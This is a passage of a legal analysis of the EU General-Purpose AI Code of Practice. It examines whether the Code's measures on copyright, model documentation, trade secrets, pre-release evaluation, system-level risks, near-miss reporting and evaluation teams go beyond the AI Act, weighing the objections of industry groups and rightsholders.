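On 28 March 2025, a coalition of rightsholders complained that the code's third draft fell short of both the AI Act and EU copyright law. Their argument had a stronger basis than the industry's, because Article 56 of the Act sets a minimum for what codes must cover but no maximum.

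Several measures in the draft support the rightsholders' complaint. Signatories would have committed only to best efforts to respect opt-outs outside robots.txt and reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites. Copyright law does not excuse a company that tried and failed to find a valid opt-out. But Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy without guaranteeing its success, so a commitment to serious efforts could satisfy the Act even if some copying still infringed copyright. The rightsholders' argument was therefore stronger under copyright law than under the AI Act.

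The final code gave the industry part of what it wanted by removing the commitment on third-party datasets, but it made the commitments on opt-outs, piracy and complaints stricter. These changes probably explain CCIA's reaction better than the objections it listed. Google signed the code but still listed departures from EU copyright law among its concerns. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the copyright chapter.

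Some rightsholders also had objections that no code could meet. *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (Preiss, 2025) reports on a letter of 19 June 2025 to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, in which about a dozen creative organisations argued that lawmakers had never designed the mining exceptions for use on this scale. That is a reason to change the directive, but the experts who wrote the Code had to take the exceptions as they were.

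### Training outside the EU

Copyright law is territorial, so each country's law governs copying within that country. Many of the largest providers are American or Chinese and can train their models at home. The European Commission's *Recital 106* page gives the legislators' view that anyone placing a model on the EU market should meet the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training takes place. Otherwise, according to the recital, providers could gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

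João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues against this on two grounds in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. First, he says, a recital cannot create a duty, and this one extends Article 53(1)(c) to places the article does not mention. Second, in his view, EU copyright law does not apply when a company copies works and trains its model entirely outside the EU, so there is nothing for the company's policy to comply with. The company would have to respect EU law only for the finished model and its later uses. Quintais published a longer report with the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, in June 2025. Preiss notes that the think tank's research was supported by Meta and Google, both of which stood to benefit from Quintais's conclusion. Quintais had made the same case in his blog post seven months before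 the report.

His post also sets out the opposing views. Abbamonte treats respect for EU copyright as a condition of entering the market, derived from Article 2 of the Act, which covers providers wherever they are established. Stieper and Denger make a similar argument. Rosati thinks applying EU law is justified because the copying is an essential part of a process that ends with people using the model in the EU. Peukert, the copyright group's co-chair, suggested a compromise in which the duty would depend on whether the provider had scraped websites on servers in the EU. Quintais replies that ordinary copyright rules would already lead to that result.

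Quintais is persuasive on copyright law but less so on the AI Act. Training a model in California does not infringe European copyright just because somebody later sells the model in Paris. But the EU can make respect for opt-outs a condition of sale without turning foreign copying into infringement. Its 2023 deforestation regulation, for example, is designed to keep products from recently cleared land off the EU market, even if the country of origin allowed the clearing. Quintais accepts that ignoring Recital 106 could at most breach the AI Act. Punishing a company that has respected the copyright law that applied to it may be odd, as Quintais argues, but it is not impossible.

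The wording of Article 53(1)(c) partly supports the recital. It requires a policy to comply with reservations "expressed pursuant to" the directive. A French newspaper can express such a reservation on its website wherever the crawler's owner is, so the article can be read as requiring respect for the reservation itself. But the article makes this part of a policy to comply with "Union law", so it is still unclear whether Union law applies. The legislators left the decisive words to a recital, whereas in the deforestation regulation they put the condition in the articles.

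The drafters gradually stopped taking a position on extraterritoriality. Quintais saw the first draft as a voluntary form of it, in which signatories would agree to follow EU standards throughout a model's development. According to Preiss, the drafters later removed the references to Recital 106, which Quintais called prudent given the legal uncertainty.

But the final measures still have no geographical limit. They cover every model a signatory places on the EU market and every crawler it uses to train one, so an American signatory promises to obey robots.txt even when it copies American websites onto American servers. The Code spells out what Article 53(1)(c) already requires if Recital 106 describes the duty correctly. But if Quintais is right, the Code adds a duty for most of that copying, which is a more substantial addition than a complaints desk or a sentence in the terms of use.

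The dispute matters less for European websites. Quintais himself thinks that EU copyright law, including its opt-outs, applies to scraping with a clear connection to EU territory. Training abroad also would not help a company whose model had memorised protected works, if the Munich court is right that such a model contains a copy of them. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, and the servers there would hold the same model wherever it was trained.

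Google has already raised the territorial argument in court. IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright?* reports that, at the hearing in Like Company, Google accepted that Hungarian law applied but argued that it could not cover training done elsewhere. A judgment adopting this argument would limit the reach of copyright law but would not necessarily decide what Article 53(1)(c) requires, so the Commission could still ask a provider that trains abroad how its policy deals with European opt-outs.

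## Contested measures: model documentation and trade secrets

The Act lists the minimum contents of model documentation, but not of the copyright policy. Annex XI covers what providers keep for the authorities, and Annex XII covers what they give to companies that build on their models. Several items that industry called excessive are in these annexes, so the dispute over them is about how precise the figures must be. The critics had a better case on a few other items.

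### The annexes and the form

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires a general description of the model, including its architecture and number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). It also requires "a detailed description" of the same elements, along with information on training data, computing power and energy use. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

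According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, downstream companies are entitled to know a model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type, provenance and curation of its training data, but not the number of data points, the computing power or the energy consumption.

In the third draft, the drafters combined both lists in a Model Documentation Form. Signatories must complete the form by the time they release a model, though in the final version they may record the information in their own format. The table compares the items Google named in its objections to the second draft with those Microsoft named in its objections to the third.

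| Item | Act | Third draft | Objection | Final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of parameters (both annexes) | Two significant figures, plus a range | Google: use bands | Two significant figures for the AI Office, a range for others |
| Architecture | Architecture (both annexes), described in detail (XI) | General description; for models with systemic risk, also details and departures from standard designs | Microsoft: describe the effects of such choices instead | General description, about 20 words |
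| Data points | Number of data points (XI) | Two significant figures | Microsoft: allow ranges | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities |
| How data were obtained | How the provider obtained and selected the data (XI) | Methods, rights to existing data, products that supplied user data | Google: licensing details expose trade secrets | Methods; rights to third-party data if not already public |
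| Synthetic data | Not named separately | Methods and models used to generate it | Microsoft: remove | Unchanged |
| Filtering | Curation (both annexes); measures to detect unsuitable sources (XI) | Any methods to address illegal or harmful content and personal data | Microsoft: the Act concerns detecting unsuitable sources | Any methods to detect unsuitable sources |
| Training compute | Computing resources used for training (XI) | Two significant figures | Google: infrastructure details are disproportionate | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
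| Energy | Energy consumption "of the model" (XI) | Energy used for training | Google: disproportionate and a security risk | The same, but "N/A" if suppliers withhold critical data |
| Compute at inference | Not named separately | Amount used for a benchmark task | Microsoft: the Act covers only development | The same, with a footnote defending it |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave Google more to object to than the table shows. It also covered the owners and locations of the training hardware, the energy mix, carbon emissions, and the names of organisations that managed data workers. The drafters had removed all of these by March. Annex XI includes "other relevant details related to the training", which might cover hardware, but it lists energy consumption, which is not the same as emissions. The model providers were therefore right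 that reporting emissions had no basis in the Act.

The drafters also shortened the time providers must keep old versions of the documentation. The third draft would have required providers to keep them until ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. The Code now requires this only until ten years after release, which matches the rule in Article 54 for the EU representatives of foreign providers. Article 53 sets no period for European providers, so the Code adds a small duty for them.

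### Exact figures or ranges

In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google asked for "bands or categories" instead of precise counts, and Microsoft wanted ranges rather than "exact numbers" of data points. But the third draft required only two significant figures, so a provider that trained a model on 14.8 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) could report 15 trillion.

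Annex XI requires the "number" of parameters and data points. A range is less precise, so on these two items the companies were asking for a looser rule than the Act's.

Exact parameter and token counts also let the AI Office check the training compute that providers report. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have needed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If officials knew only that the model had 50 to 100 billion parameters and 10 to 20 trillion tokens, their estimate would run from 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and they couldn't tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

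Under the final documentation form, the AI Office gets more precise figures than national authorities do. Downstream companies get only a range for a model's parameter count, and the top range covers every model above one trillion. Annex XII entitles these companies to the "number of parameters", so the Code requires less than the wording of the Act on this point. Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets, and the drafters might use it to justify the ranges, but it does not cover documentation for national authorities, who also get only a range for parameters.

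### Architecture and training data

Microsoft objected to requiring providers to describe how the architecture of a model with systemic risk departs from standard designs. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed that they describe "key impacts to model behavior or capabilities" instead. The original item has a good basis in the Act. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the architecture and also covers the "key design choices" and the reasons for them, and an unusual architecture is surely a key design choice. The annex's reference to a model's risk profile also supports requiring more detail about the most capable models.

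The final form nevertheless has no item on departures from standard designs. The drafters moved the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, which still requires a detailed description of the architecture but does not single out departures. Microsoft thus got part of what it wanted, although the item had a basis in the Act.

It had no such success with synthetic data, which developers produce artificially, often with another model. Annex XI does not use the term, but it requires providers to explain how they obtained their data. A company that generated much of its training data can hardly do this without describing how it generated that data. The annex covers these methods even though they may be commercially valuable. The suggested length in the final form is 300 words for the whole account of how the provider obtained and selected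 its data, including synthetic data.

Microsoft had a better argument about filtering. The third draft covered methods "to address" harmful content and personal data, whereas Annex XI refers to measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources". Detecting a problem is different from dealing with it, and the annex does not say that all personal data is unsuitable. The drafters could reply that the annex separately lists "cleaning, filtering, etc." as curation methods, and that a provider which removes harmful material is filtering its data. The form also created no duty to filter, because it covered only methods the provider had used, "if any", and a provider that did no filtering could say so.

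The final wording is closer to the annex. It covers methods for detecting sources that are unsuitable given the model's intended uses, including illegal content and personal data "leading to its unlawful processing", and no longer mentions harmful content in general. But the item on bias still covers methods to "address" identifiable biases, where the annex again uses "detect".

### Computing power at inference

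Microsoft argued that the Act covers only the compute used in development, not in inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Point 2(d) of Annex XI does refer to resources "used to train the model", but the drafters relied on point 2(e), which refers to the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

In a footnote to the final form, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, the co-chair and vice-chair responsible for the Transparency chapter, explain that this phrase includes energy used at inference as well as in training. Because energy use also depends on things outside the model, such as the hardware, they limited the item to the compute needed for a benchmark task. For instance, a provider might report how many operations its model needs to generate 100,000 tokens.

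The wording of the annex gives this reading some support. The legislators limited point 2(d) to training but did not repeat the limit in point 2(e). Models also consume energy when people use them, so a figure for training alone could leave out much of a popular model's consumption.

There are also good reasons to read the annex more narrowly. Both points belong to a list that includes information on "the process for the development". Providers must also have the documentation ready at release, before they know how heavily people will use the model. Even some supporters of reporting thought the law unclear. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) said the Act had not previously addressed energy use at inference and proposed an interpretation that would include it. According to Euronews (2024), an AI Office official said in November 2024 that the office asked providers "as a starting point" to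 track the energy used in training.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission consulted in 2026 on measuring energy use in both training and inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the existing legal duty as covering training and operations. These reports show how the duty is now commonly understood, but they don't establish what the legislators meant.

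Even if the drafters read point 2(e) correctly, the objection still partly holds. A provider could measure the electricity its model uses to generate 100,000 tokens and document it along with the energy used in training. That would cover the model's energy consumption on the broadest reading, but it would not complete the item on compute. The annex allows providers to estimate energy from compute when the energy figure is unknown, but it does not require them to report inference compute when they have measured the energy directly. The item on compute therefore adds a duty, which is light because a provider that can run the test can usually count the operations too.

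### Who sees the information

The final form specifies the recipients of each item.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General architecture, data curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| How data were obtained, synthetic data, unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
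| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training energy, inference compute | Yes | Yes | No |

Providers give downstream companies the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. If these companies need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories normally have 14 days to supply it. The code's third draft said only "in a timely manner", and the Act sets no deadline. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that providers can apparently still protect trade secrets when they answer such requests.

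The authorities receive their items only on request, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The introduction to the final chapter says requests will cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the authority's tasks at the time. The drafters removed "strictly" from Measure 1.2, the main rule on requests from the AI Office, but kept it in the introduction and on the form. This probably makes little difference, because Article 78 of the EU AI Act already limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and a voluntary code for companies could not impose such a limit on them.

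Article 78 also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, secure the data they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it. Article 53(7) extends these confidentiality rules to all documentation obtained under Article 53, including what downstream companies receive.

These rules resolve much of the trade-secret objection. To protect trade secrets, the Act limits what a provider must tell downstream companies, some of which may be competitors, but it does not limit the provider's duty to inform the authorities in the same way. Margoni and King (2026) point out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosure "required or allowed by Union law" as lawful. A provider therefore cannot withhold an Annex XI item from the AI Office just because it is secret. The objection is stronger for items outside the annex, because no legal duty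 then outweighs the provider's interest in secrecy.

Confidentiality rules cannot prevent every leak, and a company cannot restore a secret's value once competitors know it. But Oxford Law Blogs (2025) defends confidential disclosure to regulators as a way to allow oversight without publishing the information. Under the Code, documentation for the authorities also stays with the provider until the AI Office requests it.

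The industry was divided on whether the final text protected trade secrets well enough. BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its protections. Google signed, but Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice* quotes its continuing concern about "requirements that expose trade secrets". Google was criticising both the Act and the Code, and did not say which contained those requirements.

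The public has no right to see any of the form's contents. Signatories need only publish contact details for requests, though the Code encourages them to consider disclosing more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, had criticised the third draft for requiring little more than contact details. Some users would also like more information. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, adopts the form's fields on training compute and energy, which the Code does not require providers to share with their customers.

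### Public reports and performance indicators

Google's complaint about public reporting concerned another part of the second draft, Commitment 21. This would have required providers of models with systemic risk to publish at least their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, or similar documents. They could remove some sensitive commercial information and information whose publication would substantially increase risk. The drafters had already eased this commitment after providers called its first version too burdensome and said it went beyond the Act.

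The providers were right that Article 55 of the Act contains no general duty to publish risk assessments. Article 53 requires a public summary of training data, but the Commission has a separate template for that. The final Code requires providers to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only where this is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks, which largely answers the objection. For example, a provider might find that its model can exploit a common type of software flaw, and other companies might be unable to protect themselves without knowing about it. Publishing a summary would then help mitigate the risk, which Article 55(1)(b) already requires providers to do.

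The second draft also contained performance indicators, meant to show whether a signatory had carried out a measure. One was whether a signatory published its model report within five days of release, and another was how quickly it responded to whistleblowers. Google argued that the indicators created perverse incentives and distracted staff from safety. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft wanted indicators that focused on outcomes, and criticised a proposed commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on safety work.

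These may have been good reasons to change particular indicators, but they do not show that the drafters lacked a mandate, since Article 56(4) provides for such indicators. The drafters nevertheless dropped all of them from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and wrote in its introduction that stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Companies avoided a good deal of measurement and paperwork, but they also lost agreed tests they could have used to show the AI Office that they had done enough.

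## Contested measures: duties before release, system-level risks and near-misses

The Act has no annex listing what a safety assessment must contain, so both sides had to base their arguments about the safety rules on a few phrases in Articles 3 and 55. Besides the use of outside evaluators, the critics objected mainly to duties during a model's development, tests that account for the systems built on a model, the reporting of near-misses, and rules on who could serve on a company's own evaluation teams.

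### Risks during development

On its Disruptive Competition Project blog, CCIA listed new requirements for the development phase among the measures it said had no legal basis. This is wrong as a general objection to such requirements, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from "the development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. Some of these risks arise long before release. For example, thieves could copy a model during training, and a company that began its risk assessment on release day would be too late to prevent the theft.

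The legislators also expected the authorities to hear about some models before training ended. Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. According to Recital 112, providers can know this before they finish training because they allocate computing power in advance.

CCIA had a better point about models that never reach the market. The Act's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before then. Read literally, the exclusion would leave the word "development" in Article 55 with little effect. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply the duties more broadly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a qualifying model's duties run from the start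 of pre-training, the first large stage of training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, adds that all development by the original provider, before or after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle.

These provisions are consistent if a company is accountable for how it handled the risks during training only when it releases the model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but it is hard to see what else the legislators could have meant by including development.

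The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required signatories to set milestones before training a large model, such as every two- to fourfold increase in computing power. At each milestone, they would have had to check whether the model might soon reach a level of risk for which they had no safeguards. Suppose a signatory skipped these checks while training a model for the European market, then dropped the model before release because the results were disappointing. The signatory would have broken its commitment but probably not breached the Act. CCIA's objection is correct on this point, but it matters little in practice because a company cannot know in advance which models it will abandon.

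In the final text, the drafters eased the duty to evaluate models before release but did not concede that the Act applies only from release. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations during development, such as automated ones, at points they choose and justify themselves.

### The report due four weeks after notification

Measure II.9.2 of the third draft is harder to defend. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, a signatory would have sent the AI Office an assessment of it covering:

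- the techniques it intended to use in developing the model;
- the systemic risks it had identified;
- its forecasts of the model's capabilities, and any test results so far;
- its plans for further tests and safeguards;
- the risks that might arise during development itself, for instance if AI was making the company's researchers five times as productive.

Microsoft's complaint that such early results would mislead was somewhat exaggerated, because the measure covered only "available" forecasts and results, and plans "where known". It also exempted models safely derived from earlier ones. But *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* also argued that the assessment duplicated the company's safety framework and the report it would submit at release.

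Microsoft could have argued that the measure lacked a legal basis, but it did not. Article 55(1)(b) requires a company to assess and mitigate risks, but not to send its assessment to anyone. Article 52 requires a notification with enough information to show that the model meets the criteria, and the Commission can request more. The measure therefore added a duty, because a company could have assessed every risk from the first day of training, answered every request promptly and still missed the four-week deadline.

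The drafters cited Article 56(5), under which participants in a code report regularly on the measures they have taken and their outcomes. This is a reasonable basis for requiring reports from signatories in general, but a weaker one for requiring a report forecasting what an unfinished model will be able to do, since such a forecast is not the outcome of any measure.

The drafters removed the measure from the final text. The table shows what the AI Office receives without having to ask.

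| Time | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| About four weeks after notification | Assessment of the specific model | Company's general safety framework, within five business days of its approval |
| During training | Updated assessment, if the model posed significant risks in development and three other conditions applied | No regular report |
| Release | Full model report | Full model report, or an interim one followed by the full report up to 15 business days later |
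| After release | Updated report if a material change undermined the original reasoning | The same, plus an update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

Microsoft had proposed moving the useful parts of the early assessment into the framework and the release report, and this is roughly what happened. In the framework, a company must now estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached. In the release report, it must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A small part of the added duty therefore remains, because a provider can assess the model it is selling without telling officials about its successors.

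The drafters seem to have acted on the complaints about burden rather than the legal objection. In their notes to the third draft, they recorded providers' complaints that the previous version required too much paperwork for too little gain, and said they expected to streamline the process further. They also kept the release report, which Article 55 does not require either. The burden grew in one respect, because the final text brought back a fixed six-month cycle, which the third draft had dropped, for a company's most capable models. The cycle does not apply if the model has not changed, a better one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

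### Models and the systems built on them

Gasiola explains on Verfassungsblog that the Act's rules for systems depend on lists of prohibited practices and critical areas of use, whereas a model's systemic risk depends on its impact. If a software company builds a tool for sorting job applications on someone else's model, for example, the rules for high-risk systems apply to the software company, not the model's developer.

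The critics thought the third draft blurred this division. Microsoft said the Code should not oblige model providers to "conduct, mandate, or report on system-level evaluations". CCIA added that providers cannot see how their customers use a model.

Measure II.4.7 was more modest than these objections suggest. It required evaluations to take account of "reasonably foreseeable integrations" of the model into systems, where this was necessary for assessing the risk. A signatory that planned its own product would test the model with similar tools. One that had no products of its own and too little information about its customers' systems would use best efforts to obtain that information, with help from the AI Office if needed. None of this required a provider to test every product built on its model. (Microsoft's proposed amendment would have deleted Measure II.11.1, the rule on outside assessors,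 which is probably a slip for II.4.7.)

The Act supports a requirement of this kind. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use, and people can use a model only through a system. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a description of the system architecture that explains how the software components fit together. The distinction between models and systems determines who has which duties, but it does not allow model providers to ignore systems.

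In cyber offence, for example, a model that can only answer questions might explain a flaw in a company's software. The same model might be able to exploit the flaw if a system lets it run code and connect to other computers. A provider that tested only the model's answers would underestimate the risk.

The rules for systems would not make up for this. The company that sells the job-application tool has to check whether the tool treats applicants fairly, but not whether the underlying model could attack a power grid. Many general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so their providers do not have to do even that kind of assessment.

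The objection would be much stronger against a measure that made providers responsible for their customers' systems. The second draft came closer to this by requiring providers to collect information through their licences, but the drafters had dropped that requirement by March. In the final text, a provider must match its tests to the integrations it plans or considers for the model. It must also consider how companies currently use similar models, but only if it knows about those uses and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. The best-efforts duty to obtain information from customers became a recital on the importance of cooperation.

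Microsoft also got more flexibility on monitoring after release. The third draft required signatories to collect information about breaches of a model's terms of use, which is now only an example of a suitable method. Signatories must still monitor the model in systems that they provide or deploy themselves. These changes largely meet the complaint that providers cannot see what their customers do. They do not amount to a concession on the legal point, because under a recital, risk assessment should still include foreseeable system architecture and other software.

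### Harmful manipulation

The critics' main example of a system-level risk was harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the third draft required every signatory to assess. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends heavily on context and usually comes from features that companies add when they build a model into a product, which makes it especially difficult for a provider to measure in the model alone. CCIA made the narrower objection that providers could not reasonably assess the risk at model level unless the Code linked it to manipulation specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.

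The draft's wording partly explains these complaints, because it described a risk from models by referring to a ban that applies to systems. As a guide, signatories were to treat the risk as present unless they could rule out that their model would enable a system to use certain manipulative techniques. For those techniques, the draft referred to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which concern systems.

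Article 3(65) provides a better test. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, and it must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

The definition's requirement about the value chain answers most of Microsoft's argument. The chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products, to the people who use them. The definition therefore allows for harm that appears far from the model, and it does not require a provider to be able to measure the whole risk in the model alone.

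Providers can also measure part of the risk of manipulation by testing the model itself. A company might have its model try to talk volunteers into choosing a worthless investment, then compare their choices with those of people who had read an ordinary advertisement. The result would not predict how many people a fraudster could deceive with the finished product. Tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons have a similar limit, since they do not predict how many people will try to build one, but that is not generally seen as a reason to skip them.

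The drafters have more difficulty with the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Fraud and propaganda are much older than AI, and even a weak model can write a misleading advertisement, so these risks are not specific to the most capable models. But a model that can hold long conversations with millions of people and adapt its arguments to each may pose a risk that weaker models do not. CCIA was right to ask for a link to such capabilities.

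Microsoft's other argument, that Article 5 already bans manipulative systems, is weak. The ban does not require a developer to find out whether its model would make such systems possible, and a foreign propaganda agency is unlikely to obey it. Microsoft also did not propose removing cyber offence from the list, even though hacking is already illegal.

The final text kept harmful manipulation among the four specified risks, although Microsoft had wanted to make its assessment optional. The drafters rewrote the description to remove its reference to prohibited practices. It now covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and refers to significantly enhanced capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The new description fits Article 3(65) much better and meets CCIA's narrower objection.

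A critic could still object that if a particular model is no more persuasive than its weaker rivals, the risk is not specific to its high-impact capabilities. But the provider would have to examine the model to find this out, and the final text allows simpler methods if they can conclusively rule out a risk.

### Near-misses

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines such incidents by their results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near-miss has no such result, so, as Microsoft argued, a general duty to report near-misses would go beyond Article 55(1)(c).

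But the third draft contained no such general duty. Measure II.12.2 listed nine items for a report on a serious incident, and the last was "any known near-misses" in which something similar had almost happened before. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to help run its grid. In March the model issues a command that would cut off power to a hospital, but an engineer stops it. In May it issues the command again and the hospital loses power, with serious and irreversible consequences. Under this measure, the provider would have had to report only the second event, and to mention the first in that report if it knew about it. An earlier failure of the same kind is relevant information about a serious incident, so this item spelled out an existing duty.

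Microsoft wanted to make all reporting beyond confirmed incidents voluntary. The drafters changed the reporting item to cover patterns that a signatory has found in its monitoring and can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". This is slightly more flexible, but near-misses became more important elsewhere in the chapter. Signatories must consider information about them when identifying risks. A near-miss can also be a reason to reassess the safety framework or update the report on a model, and the AI Office receives any updated report within five business days.

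The third draft listed serious incidents, but not near-misses, among the reasons for updating a report. The final text added near-misses, so the failed attempt in March could lead to an updated report even if nothing happened in May, but only if it seriously undermined the provider's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The duty to reconsider those reasons follows from Article 55(1)(b), since a company cannot assess a risk properly if it ignores evidence that its safeguards nearly failed. The commitment to send the result to the AI Office without being asked comes from the Code, as it does for the other model reports. The drafters therefore did not concede the legal point on near-misses, and they removed little of the burden.

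The Code gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. This would have been a better example for critics who say the Code goes beyond the Act, because the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, but Microsoft's paper does not mention it. The Code's other deadlines are much like those for providers of high-risk systems under Article 73. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

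If thieves copied the weights but had not yet used them, the theft might not count as a serious incident under the Act. A signatory might not have to report it under the Code either, because the chapter's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The Code also requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years, up from at least 36 months in the third draft, whereas Article 55 sets no period.

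### Qualifications of evaluation teams

CCIA listed the detailed rules on evaluation teams among the measures it said had no legal basis. Microsoft objected mainly that no evidence supported these rules. It also pointed out that large companies divide the work, so researchers may design a test and security engineers run it.

Under Measure II.4.11 of the third draft, each team needed several members who met at least one of three criteria:

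- relevant research or engineering experience, shown for example by a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent contributions;
- having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation of the risk in question;
- at least three years of applied experience in a directly relevant field.

A PhD was therefore only one way of meeting one of the criteria. But the rule could still exclude competent people, such as a small team of security testers with two years' experience and no publications. Article 55(1)(a) concerns the methods of evaluation and does not mention the testers' careers, so the draft added a duty for such a team.

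The final text requires teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. It lists the same three criteria, but only as "indicative qualifications", and drops the rule that several members must meet them. In new fields, equivalent experience from study or related work can replace the three years. The security testers could now show their competence in other ways, such as the quality of their earlier tests. The text still requires competent staff, but a provider could hardly run state-of-the-art evaluations without them.

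The drafters also dropped a rule that results sent to the AI Office should be rigorous enough for a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. The final text still calls for high scientific rigour but no longer defines it by publication standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) sees a similar shift throughout the safety chapter, from detailed obligations towards principles and outcomes. This shift reduced the burden on evaluation teams. It also removed the part of the rule that the Act did not support, whether or not the drafters accepted CCIA's legal argument.

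## How the drafters and the Commission answered

The experts who wrote the Code and the officials who organised the work seldom replied to critics by name. Their answers appear in the drafts' opening statements, several sets of questions and answers, and the formal assessment of August 2025. They argued that a measure only spelled out a duty in the Act, that they had since changed the measure, or that nobody had to sign the Code. Only the first argument addresses the claim that a measure has no basis in the Act, because a milder or voluntary measure can still lack one.

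### The principles behind the drafts

All three drafts included a plan with the chairs' guiding principles. In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had been "principally guided by the provisions in the AI Act". They also drew on research, international approaches, industry best practice and the experience of providers. The Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. Industry practice is a riskier source because a drafter who borrows from it can turn what a few companies do by choice into a commitment for every signatory.

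The plan in the third draft lists seven principles. Measures had to respect the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they had to "contribute to a proper application of the AI Act". None of the principles limited the drafters to what the Act required.

The principle of proportionality came closest to limiting what the code could contain. A measure had to be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and its burden could not be excessive. But the drafters tied proportionality to the size of the risk, not to the wording of the Act's duties. A measure could therefore be the least burdensome way to reduce a risk and still be only one of several that Article 55 would accept.

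Another principle openly served the wider aim of cooperation. The drafters said many commitments were meant to support it, for example by having providers share safety infrastructure and good practice, or by encouraging civil society, academics and other third parties to help collect evidence. They cited Article 56(1) and (3) and two recitals. This is a weak basis for commitments by companies, since Article 56(3) is about who may take part in drawing up a code. In February, the model providers had complained about having to share their risk-assessment tools, a measure this principle helps explain.

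The drafters could have used the last principle to answer much of the overreach argument. They wrote that if a provider could show "equal or superior safety outcomes" by a less burdensome method, its approach should be recognised as improving the state of the art. A code that applied this to every measure would add very little to the Act, because a company could always substitute a method that worked as well. The final text has such a rule for many security measures but not for outside evaluators.

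The plan also assumed that the safety rules would cover only a small number of models and companies. The drafters said that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. They added that a company that modifies someone else's model should have duties only for its own modifications. Their judgement of what was proportionate therefore depended partly on how widely the rules would apply, which they had no power to decide. The Commission answered that question in its guidelines of July 2025.

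### The argument that a measure only spells out a duty

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, who led the work on copyright, made this argument most plainly. In their note to the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that its first measure "specifies what it means" to put a copyright policy in place. The measure has a signatory draw up a policy, keep it up to date and implement it. The argument works well here, because a policy isn't really in place if nobody carries it out.

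The third draft's list of commitments extends the argument to the other copyright measures. The copyright commitment begins "In order to fulfil the obligation" and cites Article 53(1)(c), so the drafters attributed even the complaints procedure to that provision. But the same sentence commits signatories to a policy "as well as" the remaining measures, which suggests that the drafters saw these measures as separate from the policy, the only thing Article 53(1)(c) requires.

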